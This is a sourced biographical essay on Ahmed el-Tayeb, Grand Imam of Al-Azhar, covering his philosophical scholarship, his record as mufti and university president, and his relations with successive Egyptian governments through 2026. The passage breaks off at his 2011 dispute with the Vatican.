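# Ahmed el-Tayeb: philosopher, Grand Mufti and Grand Imam of Al-Azhar

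## Philosophy, Paris and his first public offices, 1946–2010

Ahmed el-Tayeb, born on 6 January 1946, is an Egyptian scholar of Islamic philosophy who has led Al-Azhar, Egypt's largest Islamic institution, as its Grand Imam since March 2010. Georgetown University's Berkley Center writes in *Ahmed Al-Tayeb* that he is widely regarded as a pre-eminent Sunni leader. Before 2010 he had spent more than forty years as a student, professor, dean, state mufti and university president, nearly all of that time inside Al-Azhar. English-language sources also spell his name al-Tayyib, Al-Tayeb and At-Tayyeb.

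### Al-Azhar and its offices

The Fatimids, a Shiite dynasty that then ruled Egypt, founded Al-Azhar as a mosque in 972, and it grew into a university as scholars arrived from across the Islamic world, according to Fanack, a website that covers the Middle East. It later became Sunni. Today the name covers the mosque, a state-funded university, a network of schools and several scholarly councils. In 1961, the university gained its modern legal status and "Grand Imam" became the official title of Al-Azhar's head. The older title, Sheikh of Al-Azhar, is still in everyday use.

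The Grand Imam heads all of Al-Azhar. He chairs its governing Supreme Council, the Islamic Research Academy and the Council of Senior Scholars. The president of Al-Azhar University ranks below him and runs the faculties, teaching staff and student body. Journalists often confuse the two posts. For example, *Al Tayeb is an acclaimed academician*, a Gulf News profile from the time of el-Tayeb's appointment as Grand Imam, uses "President of Al Azhar" to refer to his post as president of the university.

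The Grand Mufti of Egypt works outside this hierarchy. He heads Dar al-Ifta, the state body that answers religious questions from citizens and public authorities. Its answers, called fatwas, are reasoned opinions on Islamic law and are not binding like court judgments. Egyptian courts must ask for the mufti's opinion before they pass a death sentence, but they need not follow it. In practice, Al-Azhar trains the muftis. The present one, Nazir Ayyad, in office since 12 August 2024, took his doctorate there in creed and philosophy, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti*. That is also el-Tayeb's subject. Even so, Nushin Atmaca notes in Dialogue Across Borders' July 2007 profile *Ahmad al-Tayyib* that el-Tayeb's predecessor as mufti, Nasr Farid Wasil, often contradicted the Grand Imam of the day.

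### From Qurna to a professorship

El-Tayeb comes from Qurna, a village across the Nile from Luxor in Upper Egypt. His family follows Sufism, an Islamic tradition of spiritual discipline often organised in orders under a sheikh, and traces its descent to al-Hasan, a grandson of the Prophet Muhammad. The fullest account of his youth is the official biography from the Muslim Council of Elders, an international body of scholars he has chaired since 2014. He memorised the Quran, read the traditional textbooks and attended Al-Azhar's religious institutes at Esna and Qena. He also sat in on the reconciliation councils where his grandfather and father settled local disputes, and began taking part at 25.

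The evidence that el-Tayeb is a practising Sufi leader is less clear than press profiles suggest. Arab News' *FaceOf* (2018) and Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine, both call him a hereditary Sufi sheikh. Fanack asked Al-Azhar's spokesperson about this and received no reply. His brother Muhammad leads an order, but has told Egyptian reporters that neither the Grand Imam nor Al-Azhar has any connection with it. There is good evidence of el-Tayeb's Sufi upbringing and lifelong sympathy with Sufi thought, but not of an active role in an order.

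In Cairo he studied in the Department of Creed and Philosophy at the Faculty of Theology and came first in his class in 1969. The department appointed him as a teaching assistant that September. He completed a master's degree in 1971 and a doctorate in 1977, then became an assistant professor in 1982 and a full professor on 6 January 1988.

### What "Sorbonne-trained" can mean

According to many profiles, he has a French doctorate. Gulf News, for example, reports that he earned his PhD in Islamic philosophy at the Sorbonne. But the same article gives his name as Ahmad Mahmoud instead of Ahmed Mohamed Ahmed, so it is a weak source for biographical details.

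The best evidence against the claim is an official Egyptian document, the Arabic curriculum vitae *السيرة الذاتية الخاصة بفضيلة الإمام الأكبر الأستاذ الدكتور أحمد الطيب*, which Dar al-Ifta printed at the front of a volume of his fatwas. It lists three degrees in creed and philosophy, all from Al-Azhar: a first degree in 1969, a master's in 1971 and a doctorate in 1977. It mentions France only much further down, listing a six-month stay at the University of Paris from December 1977 among his "scientific missions".

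Al-Azhar promoted el-Tayeb to lecturer on 24 August 1977, the year of his doctorate and more than three months before he left for Paris. He therefore arrived as a junior academic with a finished PhD, and six months would have been a remarkably short time to earn another. The Muslim Council of Elders has a passage headed "Scholarship in France", but it describes five years of French lessons at the French Cultural Center in Cairo and names no French degree. Arab News, Al Majalla and Fanack all place the doctorate at Al-Azhar, as does a citation from USIM (2024), a Malaysian Islamic university.

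The Al-Azhar academic Omar (2022), however, counts el-Tayeb among the Sorbonne's Egyptian graduates and assigns him to Paris IV in *Sorbonne University and the cultural impact of its scholars in Egypt*. The article deserves consideration because it appeared in the journal of the Aswan faculty where el-Tayeb was once dean. But it gives no degree, year or thesis title for him, although it gives such details for earlier sheikhs of Al-Azhar. Abd al-Rahman Taj, Grand Imam from 1954 to 1958, wrote a Sorbonne thesis on Babism and Islam. Abd al-Halim Mahmud, who held the office when el-Tayeb went to Paris, took his doctorate in 1940 with a study of the early Sufi al-Muhasibi. Given these two predecessors, a journalist could easily have assumed that el-Tayeb also held a Sorbonne doctorate.

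The name "Sorbonne" does not identify a single university. As Omar explains, France had split the old University of Paris into thirteen universities in 1970. Four of them kept premises in the historic Sorbonne buildings, and three carried the name. Dar al-Ifta's CV lists only "University of Paris", which was no longer a single institution by 1977. Paris IV may well be right, but the identification relies on Omar.

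Dialogue Across Borders makes a smaller exaggeration by calling el-Tayeb's months in Paris a visiting professorship. Dar al-Ifta's CV uses that title only for his three weeks at the University of Fribourg, in Switzerland, in May 1989. "Sorbonne-trained" is defensible only if it means that he spent about half a year in Paris on academic work after his doctorate. The stay still mattered, because he came to use French in his scholarship.

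### Abu'l-Barakat, the Ash'aris and Ibn Arabi

Three years after his doctorate, el-Tayeb published an edition of Abu'l-Barakat al-Baghdadi's short treatise on the nature of the intellect, with an introduction in French, in the journal of the French archaeological institute in Cairo. Al-Baghdadi is also the subject of el-Tayeb's best-known academic book, *The Critical Side of Abu'l-Barakat al-Baghdadi's Philosophy*, which the Cairo publisher Dar al-Shuruq issued in 2004.

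Abu'l-Barakat (died about 1165) was a Jewish physician in Baghdad who converted to Islam late in life. In his main work, the *Kitab al-Mu'tabar*, roughly "the book of what reflection has established", he went through the philosophy of Aristotle and Avicenna and kept only what he could confirm by his own thinking. The results were often drastic:

- Aristotle had defined time as the measure of motion. Abu'l-Barakat objected that people grasp time before they grasp any particular motion, and called it the measure of existence.
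- For Aristotle the place of a thing is the inner surface of whatever surrounds it. Abu'l-Barakat argued for a three-dimensional space that could exist empty.
- Aristotle's physics ties a steady force to a steady speed. Abu'l-Barakat held that the weight of a falling body keeps adding fresh impulse, which is why the body speeds up.
- Avicenna divided the soul into separate faculties. Abu'l-Barakat replied that each of us is aware of being one self that sees, hears and thinks.
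- Avicenna taught that God knows individual things only "in a universal way". Abu'l-Barakat insisted that God knows them directly.

The dispute over God's knowledge shows why Abu'l-Barakat would interest a theologian at Al-Azhar. Seventy years earlier, al-Ghazali had condemned the philosophers as unbelievers, partly because of Avicenna's position on this question. Abu'l-Barakat, himself a philosopher, argued against that position, and later theologians borrowed from him. El-Tayeb's title emphasizes this criticism rather than the alternative system Abu'l-Barakat built.

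Most of el-Tayeb's other technical writing concerns theologians of the Ash'ari school, whose theology Al-Azhar teaches. The school is named after Abu'l-Hasan al-Ash'ari (died about 936), who used his opponents' rational methods to defend Sunni doctrine. Ash'aris hold that God creates every event, including human acts, and that faith lies essentially in the heart's assent. A Muslim therefore does not stop being one by sinning or reasoning badly, which is why the school is so reluctant to practise takfir, the declaration that a professed Muslim is no longer one. El-Tayeb wrote on al-Ash'ari's theory of knowledge and rules of debate, and on existence, essence and causation in the *Mawaqif*, a fourteenth-century Ash'ari textbook. He also annotated the section on God in a handbook by al-Taftazani, another late medieval theologian.

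He also argued against living opponents. In 1982 he compared the concept of motion in Islamic philosophy with that in Marxism, which holds that motion belongs to matter itself and needs no divine mover. His long 1993 article, "Heritage and Renewal: Discussions and Responses", shares its main title with the programme of the Cairo philosopher Hasan Hanafi, who wanted to rebuild the Islamic sciences around modern needs.

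He translated two works from French on Ibn Arabi (1165–1240), the Andalusian mystic whom admirers call the Greatest Master and some Muslims regard as a heretic. He also translated the French prefaces to a concordance of the Prophet's sayings. The first Ibn Arabi translation, published in 1992, was of Osman Yahya's Sorbonne thesis, later a book, on the history and classification of the mystic's works. The second, which a Marrakesh publisher brought out in 1998, was of Michel Chodkiewicz's study of prophethood and sainthood in Ibn Arabi. Chodkiewicz (1929–2020) ran the Paris publisher Éditions du Seuil and taught seminars on Ibn Arabi, according to the introductory note to his essay *The Diffusion of Ibn 'Arabi's Doctrine*. Some English biographies, including the Nasser Youth Movement's *Professor Dr. Ahmed El-Tayeb, Grand Imam of Al-Azhar Al-Sharif*, omit the Chodkiewicz book. Dar al-Ifta's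 CV lists both translations, and Khaled Mohamed Abdou, an Egyptian researcher on Sufism, discusses them.

Abdou also summarises el-Tayeb's introduction to the Chodkiewicz translation, which shows el-Tayeb's temperament well. He gives two reasons why Ibn Arabi is hard to judge. Hundreds of works carry Ibn Arabi's name, some in print and some in manuscript, and some are forged. The prose is also beautiful and precise but deeply obscure, so one reader can reconcile a passage with Islamic doctrine while another thinks it flatly contradicts that doctrine. El-Tayeb excuses honest doubters, has less patience with people who repeat old condemnations, and concludes that suspending judgement is far better than a rash verdict of unbelief. But members of the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's main Islamist movement, had objected to the printing of Ibn Arabi's largest work, and Abdou reports that some sheikhs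 and students at Al-Azhar itself called the mystic an infidel.

### Dean and Grand Mufti

El-Tayeb's first administrative posts were small and provincial. He was dean of the Islamic and Arabic studies faculty for men in Qena from October 1990 to August 1991, and led the corresponding faculty in Aswan from November 1995 to October 1999. He was then dean of theology at the International Islamic University in Islamabad for the 1999/2000 academic year. At various times he also taught in Riyadh, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

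He was Grand Mufti from 10 March 2002 to 27 September 2003. Dar al-Ifta credits him with about 2,780 fatwas in that time, roughly five a day. At that pace most answers had to be brief, and staff presumably drafted many of them. The published volume contains about 360 fatwas, which Dar al-Ifta chose after he had become Grand Imam, so the selection reflects how his colleagues wished to present him.

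Several of these opinions follow from his theology. In answer to request no. 1365 of 2002, he ruled that nobody may attack the creed of the Ash'aris, since they belong to the Sunni community, and he extended the protection to Sufi orders that keep to the Quran and the Prophet's example. He also said that prayer behind a Wahhabi or Salafi imam is valid (both terms refer to puritan movements usually hostile to Sufism). He called such people "our brothers in religion and creed", though he considered some of them too strict. He was less accommodating at a conference in Chechnya in 2016. Al Majalla reports that he defined Sunnis there by the closely related Ash'ari and Maturidi schools of theology, the established schools of law and the Sufism of the early master al-Junayd. Fanack adds that the definition left out Wahhabism and angered Saudi clerics. The ruling on prayer and the 2016 definition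 are compatible, because a valid prayer requires only that the imam be a Muslim.

El-Tayeb gave a longer reply to a question about jinn, the invisible beings of the Quran. He accepted that they exist and can do harm, but only as far as God has decreed. He complained that Egyptians blamed jinn for every failure, from a pupil's bad marks to an unhappy marriage, and urged scholars to resist healers who claimed to control them.

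In family law he followed the classical rules and used the flexibility they allow. Request no. 735 of 2003 asked whether a bride may write into her marriage contract a right to divorce her husband. He answered that the right to divorce belongs to the husband, who may appoint a deputy, including his wife, to exercise it. If he agrees to the condition when they sign, she can later end the marriage on the terms of the contract. In other answers he ruled that a husband who takes his wife's money against her will commits a grave wrong, and that a woman may refuse the man her family has picked. He also held that a wife who refuses without good reason to move house with her husband is disobedient and sins.

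The main source for his more political opinions is Dialogue Across Borders, which cites digests of the Egyptian press, so these reports are second-hand. According to this account, he called Palestinian suicide bombings "the highest form of martyrdom" and resisted American pressure to condemn them. He also opposed a reform of the penal code. The existing code punished a wife who killed an adulterous husband far more harshly than a husband who killed an adulterous wife. He argued that the law as a whole should first conform to the sharia, and that equal treatment of the sexes was a "sub-issue".

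He was more of a reformer on procedure. He wanted specialists in banking, medicine and genetics to help answer questions in their fields, and wanted Egypt's religious bodies to agree on a single answer on critical matters. To that end, he passed some of the work of issuing fatwas to the Islamic Research Academy. The newspaper *Sawt al-Umma* attacked the decision because of the academy's conservative reputation.

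### President of the university

He left the post of mufti to become president of Al-Azhar University on 28 September 2003, and said the new job suited him better. Hossam Badrawi, a physician and politician who ran an education committee on which el-Tayeb sat in those years, remembers him as flexible and attentive, and as someone who rarely raised his voice. Badrawi (2026) wrote *Sheikh of Al-Azhar Dr. Ahmed El-Tayeb* as a friend, for el-Tayeb's eightieth birthday.

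His record in disputes was mixed. In autumn 2006 a doctoral thesis at the university called the magazine *Rose al-Yusuf* unbelieving, and a former dean of theology urged el-Tayeb to denounce the thesis. He instead appointed a committee to examine it and said the candidate would lose the degree if the work broke scholarly rules. Atmaca considers this response vague and mild, which seems fair given that el-Tayeb had spoken out against takfir earlier that year. He acted more decisively against a professor who proposed that women breastfeed male colleagues. The proposal relied on the rule that nursing creates a family tie and so lifts the limits on men and women mixing. Gulf News dates the professor's dismissal to 2008.

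His record on relations with Christians was also mixed. He opposed admitting Christians to the university, although Christian taxpayers help to fund it, and said that those who applied wanted to stir up sectarian strife. After Pope Benedict XVI gave a lecture in September 2006 that many Muslims found insulting, el-Tayeb replied with five articles in the newspaper *al-Ahram* defending Islam as a religion of reason. In another series in early 2007, he emphasized the common roots of Judaism, Christianity and Islam and told Muslims to stop treating others as enemies.

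The most lasting institution of his presidency was the World Organization for Al-Azhar Graduates, founded in 2007, which he still heads. Al-Azhar teaches many foreign students, and he has called its graduates ambassadors of Islam. The organisation gives foreign graduates a formal tie to Cairo after they return home. By 2019 it had twenty branches abroad, from Nigeria to Indonesia, and others in seventeen Egyptian provinces, according to the Nasser Youth Movement.

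His chief political opponent on campus was the Muslim Brotherhood, which the state banned but partly tolerated and which had a strong following among students. In December 2006, Brotherhood students in black masks staged a martial-arts display at the university, and within days police had arrested more than a hundred Brotherhood members. El-Tayeb said the university would "never be an open field for the Brotherhood". Newspapers repeated the remark in March 2010, when President Hosni Mubarak made El-Tayeb, a member of the ruling party, Grand Imam.

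## Grand Imam and the Egyptian state, 2010–2026

Mubarak appointed el-Tayeb on Friday, 19 March 2010, the date on which the Muslim Council of Elders (2026) celebrates the anniversary. Some sources give 10 March, but that was the day his predecessor, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, died of a heart attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EGYPT* (2010). Mubarak alone made the choice, because Gamal Abdel Nasser's Law 103 of 1961 had made the Grand Imam a presidential appointee.

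El-Tayeb sat on the ruling National Democratic Party's policies committee, which the president's son Gamal ran, and resigned from the party only in April. His opponents still held this against him in February 2012 when, according to a summary in Dialogue Across Borders, a hostile Salafi newspaper reported that young protesters at Al-Azhar wanted to purge the party's "remnants", including the Grand Imam.

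His conduct during the uprising of January and February 2011 did not help him. Egypt Independent's *Al-Azhar battles on several fronts* reported that he had disapproved of the protests during the eighteen days before Mubarak fell. One of his advisers, Hassan al-Shafi'i, said in The National's *Coalition at Al Azhar wants to end alliance with Egyptian government* that el-Tayeb had supported the revolution from its "early days". The first account is more believable, because the adviser had an obvious reason to improve el-Tayeb's record. El-Tayeb later changed his position, and by January 2012 he was arguing that people have a right to revolt against tyrants, which Egypt Independent (2012) described as a break with strict traditional interpretations of Islamic law. In January 2026 he called the revolution an important milestone in Egypt's history, according to Dialogue Across Borders (2026).

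### From appointment to election

After Mubarak fell, el-Tayeb brought together clerics and intellectuals of different political leanings to agree on what kind of state should follow. Their eleven-clause Al-Azhar Document of 2011 called for a democratic nation-state with separate branches of government and equal rights for citizens of every religion. It named the general principles of the sharia as the main source of legislation. This wording was a setback for the many Islamists who wanted specific religious commandments in the law, but in August both they and their secular rivals endorsed the document as a guide for the next constitution.

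A second charter, in January 2012, defended freedom of belief, expression, artistic creation and scientific research. Islamist parties were then winning more than two thirds of the seats in parliament. AsiaNews' *After 60 years, Al-Azhar gains independence from politicians* lists the Coptic Orthodox patriarch and the leader of the Muslim Brotherhood among the guests at the charter's launch. El-Tayeb also urged the generals who had ruled since Mubarak's fall to give up power by 25 January.

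The 2011 document had included a demand for Al-Azhar's independence, and el-Tayeb had appointed a commission to redraft Law 103. The generals enacted the redrafted law by decree and published it on 19 January 2012, four days before the new parliament first met. In *The Battle Over Al-Azhar*, Brown and Ghanem (2017) consider it clear that the generals freed Al-Azhar so that a Brotherhood majority could not remake it. The Brotherhood had long called for an independent Al-Azhar, but it objected to the way this had come about.

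The decree revived the Council of Senior Scholars. Al-Azhar had first set up such a body in 1911, with thirty members, and Nasser's law had abolished it. Under Law 103 as amended, the Council chooses a new Grand Imam in four steps:

1. The post must fall vacant. The law provides for no periodic election.
2. At least two thirds of the Council meet in closed session and pick three of their own members by secret ballot. A candidate must hold only Egyptian nationality, have Egyptian Muslim parents, and have studied at Al-Azhar's schools and in one of its faculties of religion or Arabic.
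3. In the same session the Council elects one of the three, who needs an absolute majority of those present.
4. The president issues a decree confirming the result.

The Council may have up to forty members, drawn from all four Sunni schools of law. Members must be at least 55 and hold a doctorate and the rank of professor. If every seat were full, 27 members would make a quorum and 14 votes could elect the next Grand Imam.

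The weak point was that the decree let el-Tayeb choose the first members himself. Al-Shafi'i described a plan to dilute this power, in which el-Tayeb would pick five scholars, those five would choose sixteen more, and the twenty-one would fill the remaining seats. But according to Brown and Ghanem, el-Tayeb made the initial appointments, filling over half the seats, and was then so cautious that members were dying faster than he replaced them.

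Younger clerics saw the danger at once. One coalition, which had 11,000 members according to its spokesman, wanted voters from across Al-Azhar to elect the Council. Hashem Islam, a member of Al-Azhar's own fatwa committee, told a crowd in Tahrir Square that el-Tayeb was "another Hosni Mubarak with a turban and a robe". The comparison was unfair, because el-Tayeb had just helped end the president's power to appoint the next Grand Imam. But the clerics were right about the procedure, since el-Tayeb's commission drafted the law, the generals bypassed parliament to enact it, and he gained control over the first electors.

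In February 2013 the Council's members elected a new Grand Mufti, Shawqi Allam, whereas presidents had previously appointed the mufti, according to MINA's *EGYPT’S NEW GRAND MUFTI ELECTED FOR FIRST TIME EVER* (2013).

### Why he remains in office past eighty

El-Tayeb turned 80 on 6 January 2026, and no rule required him to leave office. The draft reform law that Al-Azhar's scholars were discussing in early January 2012 included an age limit of 80. IslamToday's *Draft Law for Azhar Reform Draws Ire of Egypt's Younger Islamic Scholars* (2012) records the argument over this limit. A 36-year-old preacher complained that people lose concentration with age, and a senior scholar answered that religious leaders become more capable as they grow older.

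The decree omitted the limit, and Egypt Independent pointed out within days that the published law set no retirement age for the Grand Imam. The article on his deputies ends their service at the normal legal age, so the omission does not look like an oversight. Al-Shafi'i explained it by saying that el-Tayeb had suggested staying for only four more years, and that the generals thought such an important religious office should not change hands so quickly.

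The constitution gives him further protection. The 2012 text declared Al-Azhar independent and barred anyone from dismissing its head. It also required consultation with the Council on matters of Islamic law. According to Morsy and Brown's *Egypt’s al-Azhar Steps Forward* (2013), Al-Azhar's leaders did not particularly want this formal power. The 2014 constitution dropped the requirement, but its Article 7 kept the ban on dismissal. El-Tayeb therefore holds office until he dies, resigns or can no longer serve, unless parliament changes the law. Article 7 leaves the method of choosing a Grand Imam to ordinary legislation, and in 2017 some members of parliament tried to change the law on that basis.

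Al-Azhar did not gain financial independence and still depends on the state budget. Morsy and Brown identified this early on as the main gap in its autonomy.

### The removal of Morsi and the killings at Rabaa

Mohamed Morsi, the Brotherhood's candidate, became president in June 2012. El-Tayeb saw the Brotherhood as more political than religious and suspected that it would gradually put its own people into religious posts. But he kept relations polite, even after an apparent snub at Morsi's inauguration. When the upper house passed a law on Islamic financial instruments, for instance, Al-Azhar gave its own opinion but avoided a direct challenge.

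He gave up this caution on 3 July 2013, when he and the Coptic pope appeared beside the defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, as el-Sisi announced on television that the army had removed Morsi after mass protests. El-Tayeb said that he had faced "two bitter choices" and had taken the less harmful one. Choosing the lesser harm is a familiar argument in Islamic law, and he had reason to fear fighting between Morsi's supporters and opponents. But his presence helped the army present a coup as a national consensus, and Morsi's supporters never again regarded him as neutral.

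After soldiers killed dozens of Morsi's supporters outside the Republican Guard headquarters that July, el-Tayeb announced that he would stay at home until the bloodshed ended. On 14 August security forces cleared the protest camps at Rabaa al-Adawiya and al-Nahda squares and killed hundreds of people. El-Tayeb said in a broadcast statement that Al-Azhar had learned of the operation only from the media, and he appealed for restraint. Naharnet's *Azhar Grand Imam Seeks to Balance Tradition and Modernity* adds that he had tried to reach out to the Brotherhood to prevent further deaths. Abdelwahab (2023), in *Religious Elites and the Egyptian State*, counts Rabaa as his first serious disagreement with Sisi. El-Tayeb distanced himself from the killings but did not blame those who ordered them, and he never withdrew his support for Morsi's removal.

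Al-Azhar University's campus is close to Rabaa, and its students were more sympathetic to Islamists than those elsewhere. From the start of classes that October, they held protests demanding el-Tayeb's dismissal, and on 30 October the university called in the police.

Scholars often group el-Tayeb with Ali Gomaa, the Grand Mufti until 2013, as an opponent of the revolution. Amasha rejects the comparison in *The Ideals and Interests in Intellectuals' Political Deliberations*, describing Gomaa's politics as submission to the state and el-Tayeb's as negotiation without confrontation. This description of el-Tayeb fits most of his record, including the years under Sisi, but he went well beyond negotiation when he stood beside Sisi on 3 July.

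### The quarrel over renewal

Sisi became president in 2014 and soon began to press Al-Azhar to "renew religious discourse". In 2015 he called for a "religious revolution" against ideas and texts that he believed fed extremism. There was a serious case for this, because Egypt was fighting a deadly jihadist insurgency whose preachers quoted classical books. The government also paid for Al-Azhar's more than 9,000 schools, so Sisi could reasonably ask what their more than two million pupils were learning.

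Al-Azhar's scholars answered that Sisi had no competence in the subject. He was a former general without religious training, and he had come to power by crushing an Islamist movement. They also had the practical argument, which the Tunisian-American scholar Radwan Masmoudi had made to The National in 2012, that when Al-Azhar loses its independence, young people stop listening to it and turn to Salafi television channels. A reform ordered by the president would probably have had little effect on the people he most wanted to reach.

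El-Tayeb did accept some change. He had brought back the teaching of several schools of law side by side, and in 2013 Al-Azhar revised its curriculum to remove outdated passages, according to The National's *Who is Grand Imam of Al Azhar Sheikh Ahmed El Tayeb?*

#### Islamic State and takfir

His critics were angriest about his position on Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. El-Tayeb called its members terrorists, but in December 2014 Al-Azhar refused to declare them apostates. The refusal followed from the Ash'ari rule that a Muslim who sins, even by committing murder, remains a Muslim unless he denies the beliefs that make him one.

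Critics replied that this was a technicality. They argued that a verdict of apostasy was Al-Azhar's strongest condemnation, and that withholding it left the group with a claim to the name of Islam. El-Tayeb's position seems better, because Islamic State justified killing Muslims by first declaring them unbelievers, and Al-Azhar could hardly oppose that practice while adopting it. His position also allowed for severe punishment. In February 2015, after the group burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive, he said that the killers deserved the Quranic penalty of death, crucifixion or the loss of limbs, which classical jurists prescribe for violent brigandage, a crime that Muslims can commit.

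An incident in May 2017 tested whether he would apply the rule to people he disliked more for their opinions than for their violence. Ahmed Hosni Taha, the university's acting president, called the television presenter Islam al-Behairy an apostate for attacking the founding scholars of Islamic law. Taha apologised on a Thursday, and by Friday el-Tayeb had replaced him, according to Arab News' *Egypt Azhar university head replaced after ‘apostacy’ remarks* (2017). El-Tayeb had acted much more slowly in 2006, when he referred a thesis containing a similar accusation to a committee. Brown and Ghanem suggest a political reason for his speed in 2017, as parliament had just been considering a bill against him and any misstep was risky.

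#### Verbal divorce

In Egypt a Muslim husband can end his marriage by pronouncing a formula of divorce, with no official present. On 24 January 2017, with el-Tayeb in the audience, Sisi proposed that a divorce should count only if pronounced before an authorised registrar. He said that 40 percent of marriages ended within five years, and that Dar al-Ifta had received 300,000 questions about divorce over a similar period. The best argument for his proposal is that a wife whose husband divorces her orally and then denies it may not know whether she is still married, and may lack the proof she needs to remarry or claim what he owes her.

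The Council of Senior Scholars replied that verbal divorce had been valid since the Prophet's time without witnesses or documents. It also objected to Sisi's use of the divorce statistics, arguing that the published figures already came from registrars and judges, so compulsory registration would not reduce them. The Council accepted that proof was a problem, and said that a husband must register the divorce immediately and that the state could punish him if he delayed.

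The two sides therefore disagreed on the fairly narrow question of whether an unregistered divorce is void, or valid but punishable. This mattered a great deal to the scholars because, if the state treated such a divorce as void, a couple could be living together as married under civil law but divorced under religious law. Islamic law does offer a precedent for stricter rules, however. Twelver Shiite jurists require two witnesses to a divorce, citing a Quranic verse that most Sunni jurists read as a recommendation.

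Sisi raised the issue again in March 2023. El-Tayeb responded by calling for an international conference of scholars, because he believed only a new consensus among senior jurists could change the rule. Abdelwahab expected a compromise of this kind.

#### The bill of 2017

Three months after Sisi's speech on divorce, a member of parliament who supported him, Muhammad Abu Hamed, introduced a bill to reorganise Al-Azhar. It would have:

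- limited the Grand Imam to twelve years in office, which for el-Tayeb would have meant March 2022 if counted from his appointment
- created a committee to investigate him for misconduct and a procedure to remove him
- added lay experts and government nominees to the Council of Senior Scholars, and let the Islamic Research Academy share in choosing the Grand Imam
- moved the university's non-religious faculties to a new institution under the Ministry of Higher Education

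Abu Hamed denied acting for the presidency. Brown and Ghanem suspect that he was, since the government had recently used friendly members of parliament to introduce other controversial laws. Al-Azhar's supporters argued that the bill violated the constitution. A term limit might be defensible under Article 7, but a removal procedure is very hard to reconcile with the article's ban on dismissal. The question never reached a court because the bill failed before parliament debated it.

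Brown and Ghanem attribute el-Tayeb's victory to lobbying inside Egypt, where Al-Azhar's graduates work throughout the state and el-Tayeb could call on Sufi and regional networks. Abdelwahab attributes it to interventions by Gulf governments. Both explanations may be true, but Brown and Ghanem give more detail, describing how members of parliament approached the speaker and withdrew their support, while Abdelwahab gives the Gulf claim a single sentence.

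The government also reduced Al-Azhar's influence by standardising the Friday sermon and giving the training of new imams to the Ministry of Religious Endowments. In 2018 el-Tayeb used a ceremony for the Prophet's birthday to attack people who questioned the Sunna, the Prophet's recorded example. Sisi answered that he objected only to misinterpretations of it.

#### The exchange with Cairo University's president

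The fullest public statement of both positions came in January 2020, at Al-Azhar's conference on renewing Islamic thought. Mohamed Elkhosht, the president of Cairo University, argued that Muslims should develop new religious sciences instead of trying to revive the old ones. He said that revelation comes from God, but that human beings created Quranic interpretation, jurisprudence and the study of the Prophet's sayings, and can therefore replace them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Debate Between Al-Azhar Grand Imam, Cairo University President Provokes Nationwide Interest* reports that el-Tayeb rebuked him for coming to an international conference with improvised ideas.

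El-Tayeb also had a more substantial answer. *Is Al-Azhar Pushing the Envelope?* (Hellyer, 2020) explains that renewal (*tajdid*) is itself a traditional duty, and that el-Tayeb wanted scholars to carry it out with the tradition's own tools. He compared it to work done inside a house by people still living there. Elkhosht was right that the religious sciences are human products, but that does not make them easy to replace. As a specialist in medieval theological disputes, el-Tayeb would know better than most that people had made them. Speaking in front of el-Tayeb, who had taught Ash'ari theology for decades, Elkhosht also made claims about its history that Hellyer considers inaccurate.

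El-Tayeb then complained that Egypt still could not make its own car parts and that Arabs "buy death with our money". The audience, which had applauded him earlier, was now silent. Hellyer assumes that Arab rulers were among el-Tayeb's targets.

### Why a reformer came to be called conservative

Many Egyptian intellectuals had welcomed el-Tayeb in 2010 as a philosopher with a Sufi background who had spent time in France. Within a few years, intellectuals like them were calling him an obstacle to reform. Fahmi argues in *Why the reformist Sheikh of al-Azhar is now labelled conservative* that el-Tayeb's political priorities changed while his theology stayed the same. Until 2013 he tried to mediate between parties. After Morsi's fall, Islamists called him a mouthpiece of the new regime, and he needed to restore Al-Azhar's credibility. He did so by keeping its ranks open to conservatives whom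 the government wanted out and by refusing to follow the president's line on reform.

Hellyer puts more weight on el-Tayeb's conviction that only scholars can renew a scholarly tradition. An episode from 2012 supports Hellyer's view. Egypt Independent's *Al-Azhar rejects laws annulling its religious reference* reported that when a Salafi member of parliament proposed that Al-Azhar should no longer be the final authority on religious questions, el-Tayeb replied that nobody could make laws on its role without its scholars. He was already defending the scholars' authority before Sisi came to power, and against people far more conservative than himself.

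The first label was also partly mistaken, because he had already taken conservative positions on family law and the penal code as Grand Mufti. Liberals in 2010 had paid more attention to his stay in Paris than to his fatwas.

He is still open to change when the idea comes from within Islamic law. In February 2026 he said that a wife who helped to build her husband's wealth should receive her share on divorce, or on his death before the heirs divide the estate, according to Ahram Online's *Wives who help grow husband's wealth deserve compensation after death, divorce* (2026). This right could be worth more to many wives than official registration of a divorce. Classical jurists had discussed it, and for several years he had been asking scholars to revive it.

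### Relations since 2025

Relations with the presidency have lately been calmer, though the presidency remains the more powerful side. In July 2025 Al-Azhar reportedly issued a statement condemning the starvation of Gaza and withdrew it almost at once. Al-Azhar said the statement might have disrupted truce talks that Egypt was helping to mediate, while some press reports blamed pressure from the presidency. In either case, el-Tayeb was less free to speak on foreign policy than on divorce.

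On 11 October 2026 el-Tayeb thanked Sisi for praising Al-Azhar's scholars and its history of more than a thousand years. The newspaper *al-Dustur* reported that Sisi had made the remarks at a press conference with the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim.

A decree in the Official Gazette of 15 November matters more. In it, Sisi appointed the scholars Saif Qazamil, Abdel-Fattah al-Hawari and Muhammad al-Hafnawi to the Council of Senior Scholars on el-Tayeb's proposal, according to فيتو's *قرار جمهوري جديد بتعيين 3 أعضاء في هيئة كبار العلماء بالأزهر* (2026). The most recent earlier decree on the Council that it cites dates from 2021. If the post of Grand Imam falls vacant while they serve, the new members will have a vote and could be candidates themselves. The president must still confirm the winner by decree, and Article 5 of Law 103 has no procedure if he refuses.

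## The Muslim Council of Elders and the road to Abu Dhabi, 2011–2019

El-Tayeb had been Grand Imam for less than a year when Al-Azhar broke off its dialogue with the Vatican. On New Year's Day 2011 a bomb killed 21 people at a Coptic church in Alexandria, and Pope Benedict XVI called on the leaders of nations to protect Christians in the Middle East. The next day, according to Vatican Radio's *Vatican rejects Egypt's Muslim cleric's accusation against Pope* (2011), el-Tayeb called the appeal "unacceptable interference in Egypt's affairs". He asked why the pope had not demanded protection for Muslims when they were being killed in Iraq. The Vatican denied that Benedict had meddled.

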